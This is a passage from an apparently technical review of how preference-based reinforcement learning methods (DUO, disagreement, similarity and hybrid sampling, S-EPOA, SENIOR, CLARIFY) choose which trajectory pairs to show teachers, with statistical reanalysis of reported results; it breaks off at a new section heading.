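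Finally, the program cuts random segments from the chosen trajectories and pairs them at random. An old trajectory can still be chosen if the current policy would act in much the same way, whereas a rule that kept only the latest trajectories would exclude it.

The formula leaves out the probability that each action leads to the next state, which is unknown. This omission matters little in a simulator with deterministic physics. A less obvious weakness is that the score also depends on how much the policy varies its actions. When actions are continuous, a policy that concentrates on a narrow range of them gives those actions a high probability density. Trajectories through situations where the agent acts very consistently can therefore score higher than equally typical trajectories where its actions vary more.

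### Measuring uncertainty by an interval

DUO discards every pair for which all three reward models predict the same preferred segment, much as the method of Xie and colleagues does. It then ranks the remaining pairs by the difference between the highest and lowest predicted probabilities. For predictions of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90, the difference is 0.80.

Feng and colleagues prefer this measure because it suits small ensembles and is theoretically justified. With only three models, however, it can hardly differ from variance. For an interval of length $r$, the variance lies between $r^2/6$, when the middle prediction is halfway between the others, and $2r^2/9$, when it equals one of them. The two measures can therefore rank two pairs in opposite orders only if the pairs' intervals differ in length by less than about 15%.

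The discarding step matters more. Predictions of 0.51, 0.75 and 0.99 have an interval of 0.48, but DUO drops the pair because all the models favour the same segment. That makes sense if the goal is only to learn which segment is better. If the goal is also to learn by how much, a noisy teacher's answer to such a query could still be useful. When all the models favour the wrong segment, DUO also discards the pair before computing a score, so it does nothing to correct the shared error.

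### Spreading queries out by predicted reward

DUO's last filter represents each query by the difference in predicted reward between its two segments at each step, so a query with 50-step segments becomes a list of 50 numbers. The K-means algorithm groups these lists into $K$ clusters, and the filter keeps the query nearest the centre of each. The filter sets $K$ by the elbow method, which increases the number of clusters until adding more no longer makes them much tighter.

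With three-step segments, two queries might have predicted differences of (1.0, 1.0, 1.0) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0). They would probably fall into the same cluster, and the teacher would see only one of them, even if one query showed two walking robots and the other showed two crawling robots. A query with differences of (−2, 0, 2) would probably belong to another cluster.

Feng and colleagues chose this representation because trajectories that look very different can have similar values, so a batch with diverse states may contain many different ways of falling over. The B-Pref version of coverage has this weakness, and its greedy algorithm makes it worse by selecting outliers, whereas K-means selects a typical query from each group. These differences might explain why spreading out the batch hurt performance on Quadruped in B-Pref but apparently helped in DUO, though nobody has compared the two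 versions directly.

Predicted rewards can also hide real differences. If the reward model hasn't learned that dragging a leg is bad, queries with and without a dragged leg may look redundant. Feng and colleagues accept that the representation may ignore some features. Swapping the two segments of a query reverses the sign of every number in its list, so the same question can look very different in the opposite order.

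### What DUO achieved

Feng and colleagues compared DUO with PEBBLE and four methods based on PEBBLE, using five runs per task and a perfect simulated teacher. Of the four, SURF adds artificially varied data, RUNE uses uncertainty about rewards to guide exploration, MRN changes how the reward model is trained, and QPA selects queries from recent behaviour.

| Task | Query budget | DUO compared with the other methods |
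|---|---|---|
| Walker | 200 | Higher return |
| Cheetah | 200 | Slightly below QPA, above the rest |
| Quadruped | 1,000 | Much higher return, close to training on the true reward |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 10,000 | Much higher success rate |
| Opening a drawer | 4,000 | Much higher success rate |
| Opening a door | 4,000 or 5,000 | Similar final success rate, reached sooner |
| Opening a window | 400 | Much higher success rate |

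On the door task, DUO needed about 2,760 queries, while the other methods used nearly their whole budget. The paper gives that budget as 4,000 in the plot and 5,000 in the text, so DUO used about 31% to 45% fewer queries than the budget allowed.

The comparison with PEBBLE is the most informative about query choice, because the other methods also change different parts of the training. But DUO also differs from PEBBLE in timing. Its clustering often leaves fewer queries than a full batch, so the same budget lasts for more sessions and the agent gets answers later in training. To check whether this explained the gain, Feng and colleagues gave the other methods a similar schedule on Quadruped. All of them improved, but DUO still did best. Part of DUO's original lead, at least on Quadruped, therefore came from the timing of its queries.

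DUO also did well with B-Pref's five imperfect teachers. On Quadruped it beat almost all the other methods, but it fell slightly behind QPA with the mistaken teacher. No rule for choosing pairs can lower that teacher's error rate. The results on Walker were similar.

In a further test, one person who already knew the task answered 150 queries for DUO and another 150 for PEBBLE to teach a Quadruped to stand and wave its right hind leg. The agent trained with DUO succeeded in all ten evaluations, while the one trained with PEBBLE could hardly stand. This is encouraging, but the ten evaluations appear to come from a single trained agent per method. They therefore show that the DUO agent performed the task consistently, but not that DUO would produce such an agent every time.

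### Which ingredient does the work

When Feng and colleagues removed DUO's components one at a time, performance fell each time, so the on-policy, uncertainty and diversity filters all seem to contribute. They don't report in the main text how large each drop was or which component matters most.

Feng and colleagues go further and describe the combination as having synergy. Checking this would require knowing how much the return drops when each component is removed. Suppose the agent reaches a return of 500 without any of the three components and 900 with all of them. If their contributions added up, the three drops would total 400. A larger total would suggest that the components help one another, and a smaller one that they partly do the same job.

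The effect of the diversity filter is also hard to isolate, because without it the program asks a full batch in every session and runs out of queries sooner. Quadruped agents did better when the queries lasted longer, so a drop in performance could come from more repetition, the shorter schedule or both. A better control would keep the number of queries that clustering selects in each session but draw them at random from the shortlist. If performance matched that of clustering, the filter's benefit would come from the schedule.

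The evidence on the other two ingredients is indirect. DUO's uncertainty score is almost the same as ordinary disagreement, so it probably explains little of the advantage over methods that already use disagreement sampling. QPA, the only method that beat DUO in any of the reported comparisons, also concentrates on current behaviour. On-policy sampling is therefore the most likely source of a large part of the gain, but QPA differs from DUO in other ways too, so the comparison is not conclusive.

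## The three rules compared: early gains, fading and stability

Only one experiment, from a 2022 paper by Daniels-Koch and Freedman, seems to have compared disagreement, similarity and hybrid sampling under the same conditions. They defined hybrid sampling as disagreement minus distance. On one of their two tasks, similarity sampling's early gain faded, while hybrid sampling's lasted. But returns varied too much between runs to establish which rule is best.

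### Four teachers, two tasks, five runs

Each agent used PEBBLE to learn one of two tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated physics tasks. Cartpole balance resembles Clarke's CartPole, and walker walk requires the Walker robot to stand and move forward. Episodes in both tasks last 1,000 steps, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so the maximum score is 1,000.

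Four simulated teachers answered the queries. They shared the task's true reward, but each was most reliable in a different part of the range of the feature map $g$. The program either picked a teacher at random for each query or used max-β selection.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested four of the six possible combinations of teacher selection method and query rule. They paired random teacher selection only with disagreement sampling, and max-β selection with all three query rules. They ran each combination five times per task, for a total of 40 runs across the four combinations.

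Every comparison between query rules therefore comes from agents that always had the best available teacher. Similarity sampling may depend on this advantage. The rule avoids pairs that no teacher can judge, but it doesn't stop the program from sending a pair to the wrong specialist. In the earlier example, with specialists in speeds 1, 3, 5 and 7, the right specialist has a β of 1 for two identical clips at speed 3, while a teacher picked at random would have an average β of 0.32. Testing the two remaining combinations would show whether similarity and hybrid sampling still help when the teacher is picked at random.

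The paper doesn't give the query budget, the feedback schedule or the segment length, so readers have to get these from the released code. In an appendix, Daniels-Koch and Freedman say they chose their hyperparameters (the algorithm's settings) "somewhat arbitrarily". For B-Pref, Lee and colleagues tuned theirs separately for every task. A rule that did badly in the 2022 experiment might do better with different settings.

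### Final returns

The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the final returns over five runs:

| Teacher | Query rule | Cartpole balance | Walker walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Disagreement | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most reliable | Disagreement | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most reliable | Similarity | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most reliable | Hybrid | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Similarity sampling has the lowest mean of the three rules on cartpole and the highest on walker. Hybrid sampling has the highest mean on cartpole and the second highest on walker, 11 points below similarity sampling. Daniels-Koch and Freedman conclude that similarity sampling made performance worse on cartpole and hybrid sampling improved it, and that all three rules were comparable on walker.

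These numbers are reported as final episode rewards. If that means the reward of one episode per run, some of the variation comes from chance in that episode rather than from the quality of the agent. A cartpole agent that usually balances the pole but drops it in the final episode would count as a failure. An average over many evaluation episodes late in training would be less noisy.

### The learning curves

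On cartpole, the curve for similarity sampling rises early and then declines. The hybrid curve has the same early rise, then levels off above the disagreement curve. On walker, the three curves are close together, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman call the hybrid curve "particularly stable".

The early rise is the best evidence in the paper for the idea behind similarity sampling. Such a gain could be useful even if it doesn't last, because a project with a small budget might stop before the decline. But the paper gives no number for the peak's height, and a peak followed by a decline can easily appear by chance.

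Random fluctuations alone could make similarity sampling appear to gain and then fade on cartpole. Suppose its true return was flat and the final standard deviation of 262 came entirely from fluctuations within runs. The average of five runs would then fluctuate with a standard deviation of 117. Among 20 independent points on that curve, the highest would be about 220 above the true return on average, and the curve would usually fall after it. This estimate is pessimistic, since some of the spread probably comes from lasting differences between runs. A fairer test would measure the change in each run between two points chosen in advance, such as a quarter of the way through training and the end.

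The averaged curve also doesn't show whether every run declined. Three runs ending at 771 and two at 293 would give the reported mean and standard deviation for similarity sampling, but so would five runs spaced evenly from 249 to 911. If only two runs collapsed, an explanation of the fade also has to cover why the other three didn't.

### How much five runs can show

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend Welch's t-test for comparing two reinforcement learning algorithms. It divides the difference between the two means by its standard error. With five runs per rule and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the standard error is

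$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{5}}$$

For hybrid and disagreement sampling on cartpole, the standard error of the difference between the means is the square root of (196² + 334²)/5, or about 173. The difference itself is only 38.

The table below shows the test results for every comparison the design allows. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the two methods were equally good.

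| Task | Comparison | Difference | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Hybrid minus disagreement | 38 | 173 | 0.83 |
| Cartpole | Hybrid minus similarity | 214 | 146 | 0.18 |
| Cartpole | Disagreement minus similarity | 176 | 190 | 0.38 |
| Cartpole | Most reliable minus random teacher | 360 | 213 | 0.13 |
| Walker | Hybrid minus disagreement | 49 | 53 | 0.38 |
| Walker | Similarity minus disagreement | 60 | 44 | 0.23 |
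| Walker | Similarity minus hybrid | 11 | 33 | 0.75 |
| Walker | Most reliable minus random teacher | 631 | 93 | 0.0005 |

The only clear result is the effect of the teacher on walker. It remains clear after correcting for eight comparisons, which lowers the significance threshold from the usual 0.05 to about 0.006. None of the differences between query rules comes close to either threshold.

This conclusion is weaker than the paper's. Daniels-Koch and Freedman write that choosing the most reliable teacher "significantly improves performance" on both tasks, but on cartpole a gap of 360 points could plausibly be due to chance. Their introduction also lists queries within one teacher's competence among the simple modifications that can significantly improve performance, but the final returns don't support including them. However, they present the formal problem and the code as their main contribution,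 and the ranking of query rules is a small part of the paper.

The data also don't show that the rules are equally good. On cartpole, a 95% confidence interval for hybrid sampling's lead over disagreement sampling runs from about −380 to 455. The experiment could hardly have detected any improvement over disagreement sampling. Even a rule that scored a perfect 1,000 in all five runs would lead by only 244 points on cartpole (standard error 149) and 110 on walker (standard error 42). Neither lead would be significant at the 0.05 level, because five runs of disagreement sampling leave its true mean too uncertain.

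More runs would help, but the number needed depends on the size of the difference. If hybrid sampling's true lead on walker were the observed 49 points, an experiment with about 46 runs per rule would have an 80% chance of detecting it. On cartpole, a true lead of 38 points would require about 800 runs per rule for the same chance of detection. A lead that small hardly matters in practice, so researchers are unlikely to run such an experiment.

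Comparisons based on five runs can mislead. Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm on Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). In a second example, they compared two versions of an algorithm. With five runs each, the p-value was 0.1, and they calculated a 51% chance of missing a true difference as large as the one observed. With ten runs each, the p-value fell to 0.0037.

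They also show that five runs tend to underestimate the true standard deviation, by 6% on average and quite often by much more. The standard errors above may therefore be too small. (They would also be 11% too small if the paper's standard deviations come from a formula that divides by the number of runs instead of by one less, as some software does by default.)

Five runs were normal for the field. Colas and colleagues cite a 2017 review in which all the deep reinforcement learning papers used five or fewer, but they recommend at least 20 just to estimate the spread across runs.

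### A smooth curve and a small spread

Daniels-Koch and Freedman describe the hybrid curve on walker as stable, referring to how smoothly it rises. Similarity sampling has by far the smallest spread in final returns on that task, at 21 points against 71 for hybrid sampling. In Chan and colleagues' terms, hybrid sampling may have been more stable within runs, while similarity sampling was more reproducible across runs.

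The evidence for the first half of that claim is weak, because the curve is an average. If five runs fluctuate independently, their average fluctuates less than half as much as each run does. A smooth average can therefore hide individual runs that rise and fall at different times.

The spread is easier to assess. With five runs, no run can be more than two standard deviations from the mean, so every similarity run on walker must have ended above 900. Hybrid sampling was less consistent. Its mean was 939 and no run could score above 1000, so a standard deviation of 71 means at least one run ended below 875.

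A standard test for comparing variances gives a p-value of about 0.04 for the difference between these two spreads, and 0.01 for similarity against disagreement sampling. These are the smallest p-values for any difference between the query rules. But the test assumes returns are normally distributed, which is doubtful near the maximum score, and one poor run out of five can make a spread look large. These results justify retesting similarity sampling's reproducibility on walker with more runs.

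On cartpole, hybrid sampling has the smallest spread. All five hybrid runs ended above 400, while the same arithmetic shows that at least one disagreement run ended at about 390 or lower. Avoiding such failures could matter more than a small gain in the mean to someone training a single agent. But five runs is again a very small sample. If hybrid sampling failed one time in five, it would still get through five runs without a failure 33% of the time.

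The mean is also a poor summary of the disagreement results on cartpole. Three runs at 1,000 and two at 390 would give the reported 756 ± 334. In that case, raising one of the 390 runs to 580 would have been enough for disagreement sampling to match hybrid sampling's mean.

### Why similarity sampling might fade

Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest that similarity sampling's early gain faded on cartpole "possibly due to a bias toward uninformative queries". The earlier calculation implies such a bias if the feature map tracks the reward. Hybrid sampling avoids nearly identical pairs, which would explain why it kept its early gain.

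The problem might grow during training partly because a good cartpole agent does much the same thing all the time. Once the pole stays upright, most new clips show it standing almost still, so the closest pairs in the pool would be even closer than at the start.

Uninformative later answers explain slow learning better than they explain a decline in return. If those answers contained no information at all, we would expect the reward model to stay roughly as good as it was at the peak and the agent to keep its return, so something else must lower the return. One plausible explanation is that the agent moves on to behaviour for which the reward model's predictions are wrong, and uninformative answers fail to correct them. This resembles what happened on Pong when Christiano and colleagues asked all their queries at the start. The return may also fall because close pairs are answered wrongly,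 or because queries are about behaviour that the agent has already abandoned.

The explanation also has to account for walker, where the same rule reached 950. Perhaps the feature map on walker was less closely tied to the reward, so that paired trajectories that were close in $g$ still differed in reward. This would be easy to check by recording the true reward difference for every selected pair on both tasks.

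Most of the explanation is easy to check with simulated teachers, because the program has each teacher's β and both true rewards and could use them to calculate the Fisher information in every answer. If the explanation is right, the information per answer should be low before the return starts to fall, and higher for hybrid sampling at the same stage of training.

A stronger test would save the agent, the reward models and the stored experience near the peak of a similarity run, and continue training from copies in three ways:

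- **Keep using similarity sampling.** This repeats the original condition and shows how often the fade occurs.
- **Ask no more queries.** The reward models stay as they are while the agent goes on training.
- **Switch to disagreement sampling.** The agent gets the same number of answers, but about different pairs.

If the return falls with similarity sampling but holds steady when the queries stop, the later answers are causing the drop, rather than a lack of information. If it falls in both of those cases but not after the switch to disagreement sampling, the agent needed better answers than similarity sampling supplied. A fall in all three cases would point to a problem outside the choice of queries, such as instability in the reinforcement learning. Copies of the same run share their early history, so this comparison should need fewer runs than one between agents trained separately from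 the start.

The timing of the fade would also help explain it. The reward model stops changing once the query budget runs out. If a 2022 cartpole agent was still improving when its queries ran out and only then declined, new queries can't have directly caused the decline, though the reward model might still have had flaws that better queries would have fixed.

Hybrid sampling's success on cartpole has several possible explanations. Compared with similarity sampling, it selects pairs that are further apart, which probably makes the answers more informative and less random. It also favours pairs on which the reward models disagree, which may more often involve new behaviour. Any of these differences could have preserved the early gain, if the gain was real.

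### The missing controls

None of the four combinations used uniform random sampling, so we don't know whether similarity sampling did worse than random sampling on cartpole, or whether disagreement sampling did better. Disagreement sampling may add little on such tasks, since Lee and colleagues saw no gain from it on Walker and Clarke saw none on CartPole.

However, those experiments used teachers who were equally reliable on every query. With specialised teachers, disagreement sampling could do worse than random choice. In the speed example, the models' predictions varied most for the pairs with the largest difference in speed, and no specialist can judge those pairs. If this also happened in the 2022 experiment, hybrid sampling might have beaten disagreement sampling only because it avoided some of this harm, and uniform sampling might have done just as well.

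Daniels-Koch and Freedman always used four specialist teachers. A run with one generally reliable teacher would show whether the results depend on the teachers' expertise. B-Pref provides suitable teachers, and *RIME* (2024), a paper on learning from noisy preferences, repeats the definitions of five of them. A perfect teacher can judge every pair, so if hybrid sampling still beat disagreement sampling with that teacher, the advantage couldn't come from avoiding inter-domain queries.

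The paper reports only returns. It would also help to report the average β of the queries each rule selects. Similarity sampling should raise this average, and if it doesn't, the rule isn't working as Daniels-Koch and Freedman intended.

A real designer would have to guess the feature map, so a useful experiment would keep the teachers' specialities the same and give the query rule a slightly wrong map. A second experiment could use a completely irrelevant map as a control. If pairs that are similar in an irrelevant feature produced the same early gain, the gain would have nothing to do with the teachers' competence.

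Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest three ways to test specialised human teachers: using experts on tasks that require special knowledge, training different people to evaluate different tasks, or limiting each person's information about the task. The last seems the cheapest. An experimenter could, for example, show one person a clip of only the robot's legs and another a clip of only its torso, then measure how often each is right. This would create known specialities without real experts. It would also test the assumption behind the simulated teachers that reliability falls off smoothly with distance.

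### No replication so far

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison, although Daniels-Koch and Freedman released their code as a modified version of B-Pref. The closest follow-ups, by Barnett and colleagues and by Freedman and colleagues, study the choice of teacher and draw their queries at random, so their results don't test the 2022 ranking of query rules. Barnett and colleagues say their work could be extended to teachers whose β varies with the situation, as it does in the 2022 model.

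Freedman and colleagues cite the 2022 paper as evidence that unrecognised differences between teachers can distort the learned reward. This is reasonable, since the paper's strongest result is the large effect of teacher choice on walker. They don't cite it as evidence for similarity or hybrid sampling.

Disagreement sampling remains a common default. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it a standard approach and uses it for both PEBBLE and a new method based on PEBBLE, with 100 labels on Walker and 1,000 on opening a door. Because both methods choose queries the same way, the comparison gives no evidence about whether another rule would do better.

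Even a small replication would be useful. The biggest difference between query rules in the 2022 table is hybrid sampling's lead of 214 points over similarity sampling on cartpole. If the true difference is that large, about 20 runs per rule would detect it 80% of the time. Adding 20 runs with uniform sampling, the most important missing control, would increase the computation by 50%.

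## Pairs too alike to judge

Similarity sampling assumes that a teacher judges a pair more reliably if its two segments are alike. Several later papers start instead from the observation that people often can't tell which of two very similar segments is better, and conclude that the program should ask about pairs with a visible difference. Both views can be right because they concern different teachers. Daniels-Koch and Freedman's specialists struggle with a pair of very different segments because it takes them outside what they know. The later papers assume one teacher who understands the whole task and struggles only when the difference is too small to see.

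Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, where a robot plans by simulating many action sequences and refining the best ones over several rounds. By the last round the candidates are nearly the same, and the researchers expected comparisons among them to give unreliable labels. Their method therefore keeps some candidates from every round and picks pairs from the combined pool by information gain.

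### Alike in features, motion or return

Two segments can be alike in one respect and not in another. Suppose the feature map $g$ measures only speed:

| Pair | Speed | Motion | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moments of one steady walk | Alike | Alike | Alike |
| A walk and a hop at the same speed, with a reward for speed only | Alike | Different | Alike |
| The same walk and hop, with a reward for smoothness too | Alike | Different | Different |
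| Two car journeys, identical until one car hits a pedestrian | Alike | Alike | Different |

A walk and a hop are easy to tell apart, but if only speed matters and both are equally fast, the teacher has no reason to prefer either. The two car journeys differ for only a fraction of a second of film, yet a person who notices the difference will answer at once. So the size of the visible difference between two trajectories doesn't determine how reliably a teacher can choose between them.

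### How people do on close pairs

The direct evidence comes from small tests. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) themselves labelled 60 pairs of 1.5-second clips for each size of return gap. Their answers agreed with the true reward less often as the gap shrank. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with the option to skip a pair, using gaps of 300, 100 and 10 on two robot-arm tasks and 30, 10 and 1 on Walker. With smaller gaps, they skipped more pairs and made more mistakes on the rest. The labellers in both papers knew the tasks well, so an outsider might do worse.

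In *DAPPER* (2025), people could call a pair indistinguishable, and they did so for around 60% of the pairs that were hardest to tell apart. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty, and always right on the easier pairs. Out of 100 of the hardest pairs, that makes about 60 ties and at most 8 wrong answers. If they had to choose every time and guessed on those 60, they would give about 30 more wrong answers. Much of the damage from close pairs may therefore come from forcing a choice.

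The S-EPOA and CLARIFY tests sorted pairs by return, so they don't show how well people judge clips that look alike but have different returns. Their results also fit the Bradley-Terry formula, which predicts many wrong answers when the gap in return is small. Training a reward model with that formula accounts for those errors, so they become a serious problem only if people err more often on close pairs than the formula predicts.

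### Why disagreement favours close returns

Mu and colleagues argue that disagreement sampling worsens the problem by favoring such pairs. They state in a proposition that the ensemble's disagreement grows as the gap between the two true returns shrinks.

The argument starts from an ensemble whose estimates of a segment's return are independent draws from a bell curve. The curve is centred on the true return, and its standard deviation $c$ is the same for every segment. For a pair with a true gap of $\Delta$, the predicted gap then has mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,c$, whichever pair it is. Each model converts its predicted gap into a probability with the logistic function, which is steepest at zero and almost flat far from it. The same spread of predicted gaps thus produces a wide spread of probabilities when $\Delta$ is near zero and a narrow one when $\Delta$ is large.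 The variance has no exact formula, but a standard approximation gives

$$\mathrm{Var}\approx\mu(1-\mu)\left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right),\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/t}},\qquad t=\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi c^2}{4}}$$

Since $t$ doesn't depend on $\Delta$, only $\mu(1-\mu)$ changes from pair to pair, and it peaks at $\Delta=0$.

The weak point is the assumption about errors. A reward model that overrates one clip will also overrate a near-copy of it, so the two errors largely cancel in the predicted gap. If $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the variance of the predicted gap is $2c^2(1-\rho)$ instead of $2c^2$, and $c^2$ in the formula for $t$ becomes $c^2(1-\rho)$. The errors are also unlikely to be the same size everywhere, because an ensemble is usually less certain about unfamiliar behaviour. Both changes can reverse the ranking:

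| Pair | Gap Δ | Error c | Correlation ρ | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal returns, unrelated behaviour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Different returns, unrelated behaviour | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Equal returns, nearly identical clips | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Different returns, unfamiliar behaviour | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.143 |

The proposition compares pairs like the top two rows. It gives a good reason to expect disagreement sampling to pick clips with similar returns, but not to expect it to pick clips that look the same. This also explains the apparent conflict with the earlier speed example, where disagreement was highest for the largest difference in speed because the models' errors grew with the distance between the segments.

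The assumption that the estimates centre on the true return is also doubtful early in training.

The CLARIFY experiments provide some evidence for the predicted effect. A simulated teacher skipped every pair whose returns were too close. On four tasks, it could answer 36% to 50% of the pairs chosen, apparently at random, for a plain reward model, but only 13% to 32% of those chosen by disagreement.

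Hybrid sampling could choose pairs that are harder for an ordinary teacher to judge than those chosen by disagreement sampling. Subtracting the distance favours pairs with similar features, and if the feature map tracks the reward, those pairs also tend to have similar returns.

### Comparing different skills

S-EPOA, the algorithm that Mu and colleagues built on this argument, tries to compare behaviours that differ in kind. Before the first query, the agent learns a range of skills without any reward for the task. A skill is a list of ten numbers that the policy takes as an extra input, and training encourages different lists to produce recognisably different behaviour. A small network then learns to predict the return $R(z)$ of each skill $z$ under the current reward model. For a pair of segments from skills $z_0$ and $z_1$, the score is

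$$\left(1+|R(z_0)-R(z_1)|\right)\cdot\left(1+\mathrm{Var}\right)$$

The program scales the return gap and the ensemble's variance to run from 0 to 1 before combining them. A pair with a gap of 0.6 and a variance of 0.7 scores 2.72, while a pair with 1 on one measure and 0 on the other scores 2. Unlike the 2022 hybrid, this rule gives higher scores to pairs that are farther apart, but it measures distance by the gap in predicted return.

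The tests covered four locomotion tasks and three robot-arm tasks with five runs each. The budgets were 1,000 queries for Cheetah and Walker, 2,000 for Quadruped and 30,000 for the arm. S-EPOA did better than PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and RIME in most of them, and the lead held as the teacher's error rate rose. The share of queries that the teacher could tell apart also rose:

| Task | Disagreement | Skill-based selection |
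|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 33% | 48% |
| Walker, running | 24% | 46% |
| Quadruped, walking | 36% | 38% |
| Quadruped, running | 25% | 29% |

But the simulated teacher suits S-EPOA, which looks for skills whose whole trajectories have different predicted returns. The teacher answers at random whenever the two *whole trajectories* have nearly equal returns, whatever happens in the clips. It is also harsh. At the highest error rate, with an average return of 400 over 1,000 steps, it guesses on any pair of trajectories whose returns are less than 120 apart. Spread evenly over the episode, a difference of 120 is a gap of 6 per 50-step clip, and a Bradley-Terry teacher with β = 1 would judge clips that far apart correctly more than 99% of the time.

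More reliable answers can't fully explain the gain either. In the ablation on Quadruped running, skill-based selection outperformed disagreement-based selection even with the same pretraining, although the table shows only a slight rise in distinguishable pairs on that task. S-EPOA also learned faster than the other methods when the teacher made no errors. Part of that advantage comes from its pretraining, which significantly improved results with either query rule and lasted 500,000 to a million steps, compared with 9,000 for PEBBLE.

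Mu and colleagues also labelled 20 queries per run from S-EPOA and three other methods. Their labels matched the true reward more often on S-EPOA's queries than on those from the other methods.

### Clips that move in different directions

Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, use the movement of a robot's gripper to find pairs that people should find easy to compare. Their rule has two filters:

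1. **Enough motion.** For each pair, the program estimates how densely the gripper's positions cluster in the two clips. A gripper that hovers in one place gives a high density. The program keeps the 30% of pairs with the lowest densities.
2. **Different directions.** For each remaining clip, the program finds the main direction of motion by principal component analysis, which fits the line along which the positions vary most. It then picks pairs whose directions have the lowest cosine similarity.

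Principal component analysis finds a line through the gripper's path but not the direction of travel along it. Two clips of a gripper moving left to right can therefore score as identical (+1) or opposite (−1), unless the code fixes the sign by convention. A reimplementation should set the sign using the gripper's displacement from start to finish.

The test used six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as locking a door and pressing a handle, with five runs each. Four tasks used 250 queries and the other two used 1,000. Adding the method raised the average success rate from 53% to 86% for PEBBLE and from 54% to 97% for MRN. On the door-lock task, the MRN version came close to 100% with 250 queries, while other methods needed 1,000 or more.

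These figures also reflect a second component, an exploration bonus that steers the agent towards rarely visited states that resemble those in preferred clips. In the ablation, each component alone beat plain MRN. The query rule accounted for most of the improvement on the door lock, while the exploration bonus contributed more on the handle.

The teacher in these tests always followed the true reward, so the rule must have helped in some way other than making pairs easier to judge, perhaps by removing clips in which almost nothing happens. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong, success fell sharply on both tasks they tried. The method could have a further advantage with human teachers if people make fewer mistakes on the pairs it selects, but the experiments don't measure this.

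### Learning which pairs are clear

Similarity sampling requires a designer to guess the feature map. CLARIFY learns one from the teacher's answers, including the skipped queries. It works with a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour and trains a network that turns each clip into a list of numbers, so that the distance between two lists shows how easily the teacher could rank the clips. Two training losses shape these distances:

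- The *ambiguity loss* pushes two clips apart if the teacher could rank them and pulls them together if the teacher skipped the pair.
- The *quadrilateral loss* takes two answered queries at a time. It pulls the two preferred clips together, does the same for the two rejected ones, and pushes preferred clips away from rejected ones. Fifty answers make 1,225 such combinations, which helps when labels are scarce.

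Clips with similar returns end up close together, so the learned distance roughly tracks the return gap. The program then divides the distances into intervals and checks how often the teacher could answer past queries in each. If there are only two intervals, and the teacher answered 80% of the queries in one and 40% in the other, CLARIFY's formula makes the program 13 times as likely to keep a candidate pair from the first interval as one from the second. From the pairs it keeps, the program picks those with the most disagreement.

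Mu and colleagues tested it on seven arm tasks (1,000 queries), Cheetah (500) and Walker (200), with six runs each. The teacher skipped a pair if the gap was below 50%, or in a harder version 70%, of the average return of a clip. CLARIFY had the best average on all nine tasks in the 50% version and on eight in the harder one. For four tasks they also report how many selected pairs the teacher could answer. The scores below are success rates for the arm and returns for Walker, all at 50%:

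| Task | Clear: plain | Clear: disagreement | Clear: CLARIFY | Score: plain | Score: disagreement | Score: CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 47% | 32% | 76% | 14% | 57% | 77.5% |
| Hammering a nail | 50% | 13% | 63% | 0.1% | 15% | 27% |
| Sweeping into a target | 37% | 26% | 69% | 23% | 61% | 68% |
| Walker | 36% | 16% | 47% | 323 | 646 | 796 |

"Plain" is the ordinary reward model with apparently random queries. Disagreement sampling got the fewest usable answers on every task and still trained much better agents than the plain model did. On the hammer task, if skipped queries count towards the budget, it learned more from about 130 answers than the plain model learned from about 500. The share of clear pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well a rule will do. (Their comparison across budgets from 100 to 2,000 queries needs care, because at 1,000 queries the column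 labelled as the plain model repeats the averages for disagreement sampling.)

Another ablation supports this. Choosing only pairs at the distances most likely to give clear comparisons reduced the success rate from 77.5% to 61% on the dial and from 68% to 49% on sweeping, where it did worse than disagreement sampling alone. Mu and colleagues suspect that the selected queries were too much alike. CLARIFY seems to work because it removes many pairs that are too hard to judge and then looks for informative ones among the rest.

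A test with human labellers gave a similar result. The labellers, again the paper's own authors, gave 100 responses per run on Walker, with three runs per method. They could answer 63% of CLARIFY's queries and got 87% of those right. With disagreement sampling, they could answer 53% and got 67% of those right. Per 100 queries, CLARIFY therefore got about 55 correct and 8 wrong answers, compared with 36 correct and 18 wrong. The agents' returns were 421 with CLARIFY and 266 with disagreement sampling.

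### A small change that flips the answer

Rules that drop pairs of similar-looking clips can discard important pairs. *STRAPPER* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that drives straight. In a nearly identical clip, the car fails to avoid a pedestrian. In a third, a car drives crookedly but safely. People prefer the straight, safe drive to the crooked one, but they prefer the crooked one to the one that fails to avoid the pedestrian, so a tiny change to one segment reverses the label. The paper calls this the similarity trap.

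Their concern is data augmentation, which gets more training data from a few labels by altering clips slightly and assuming that the answers stay the same. The example also matters for query choice, because comparing the two straight drives isolates the fatal moment, with everything else equal. A rule that requires different motion would discard that pair. Disagreement sampling could also miss it if none of the reward models had learned that hitting people is bad.

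Kang and colleagues warn that a pair of very similar clips is hard to learn from even when the label is correct, because the reward model has to infer which step accounts for the preference. Using shorter segments around the point where the clips diverge would leave fewer steps to consider.

### Two answers to one prompt

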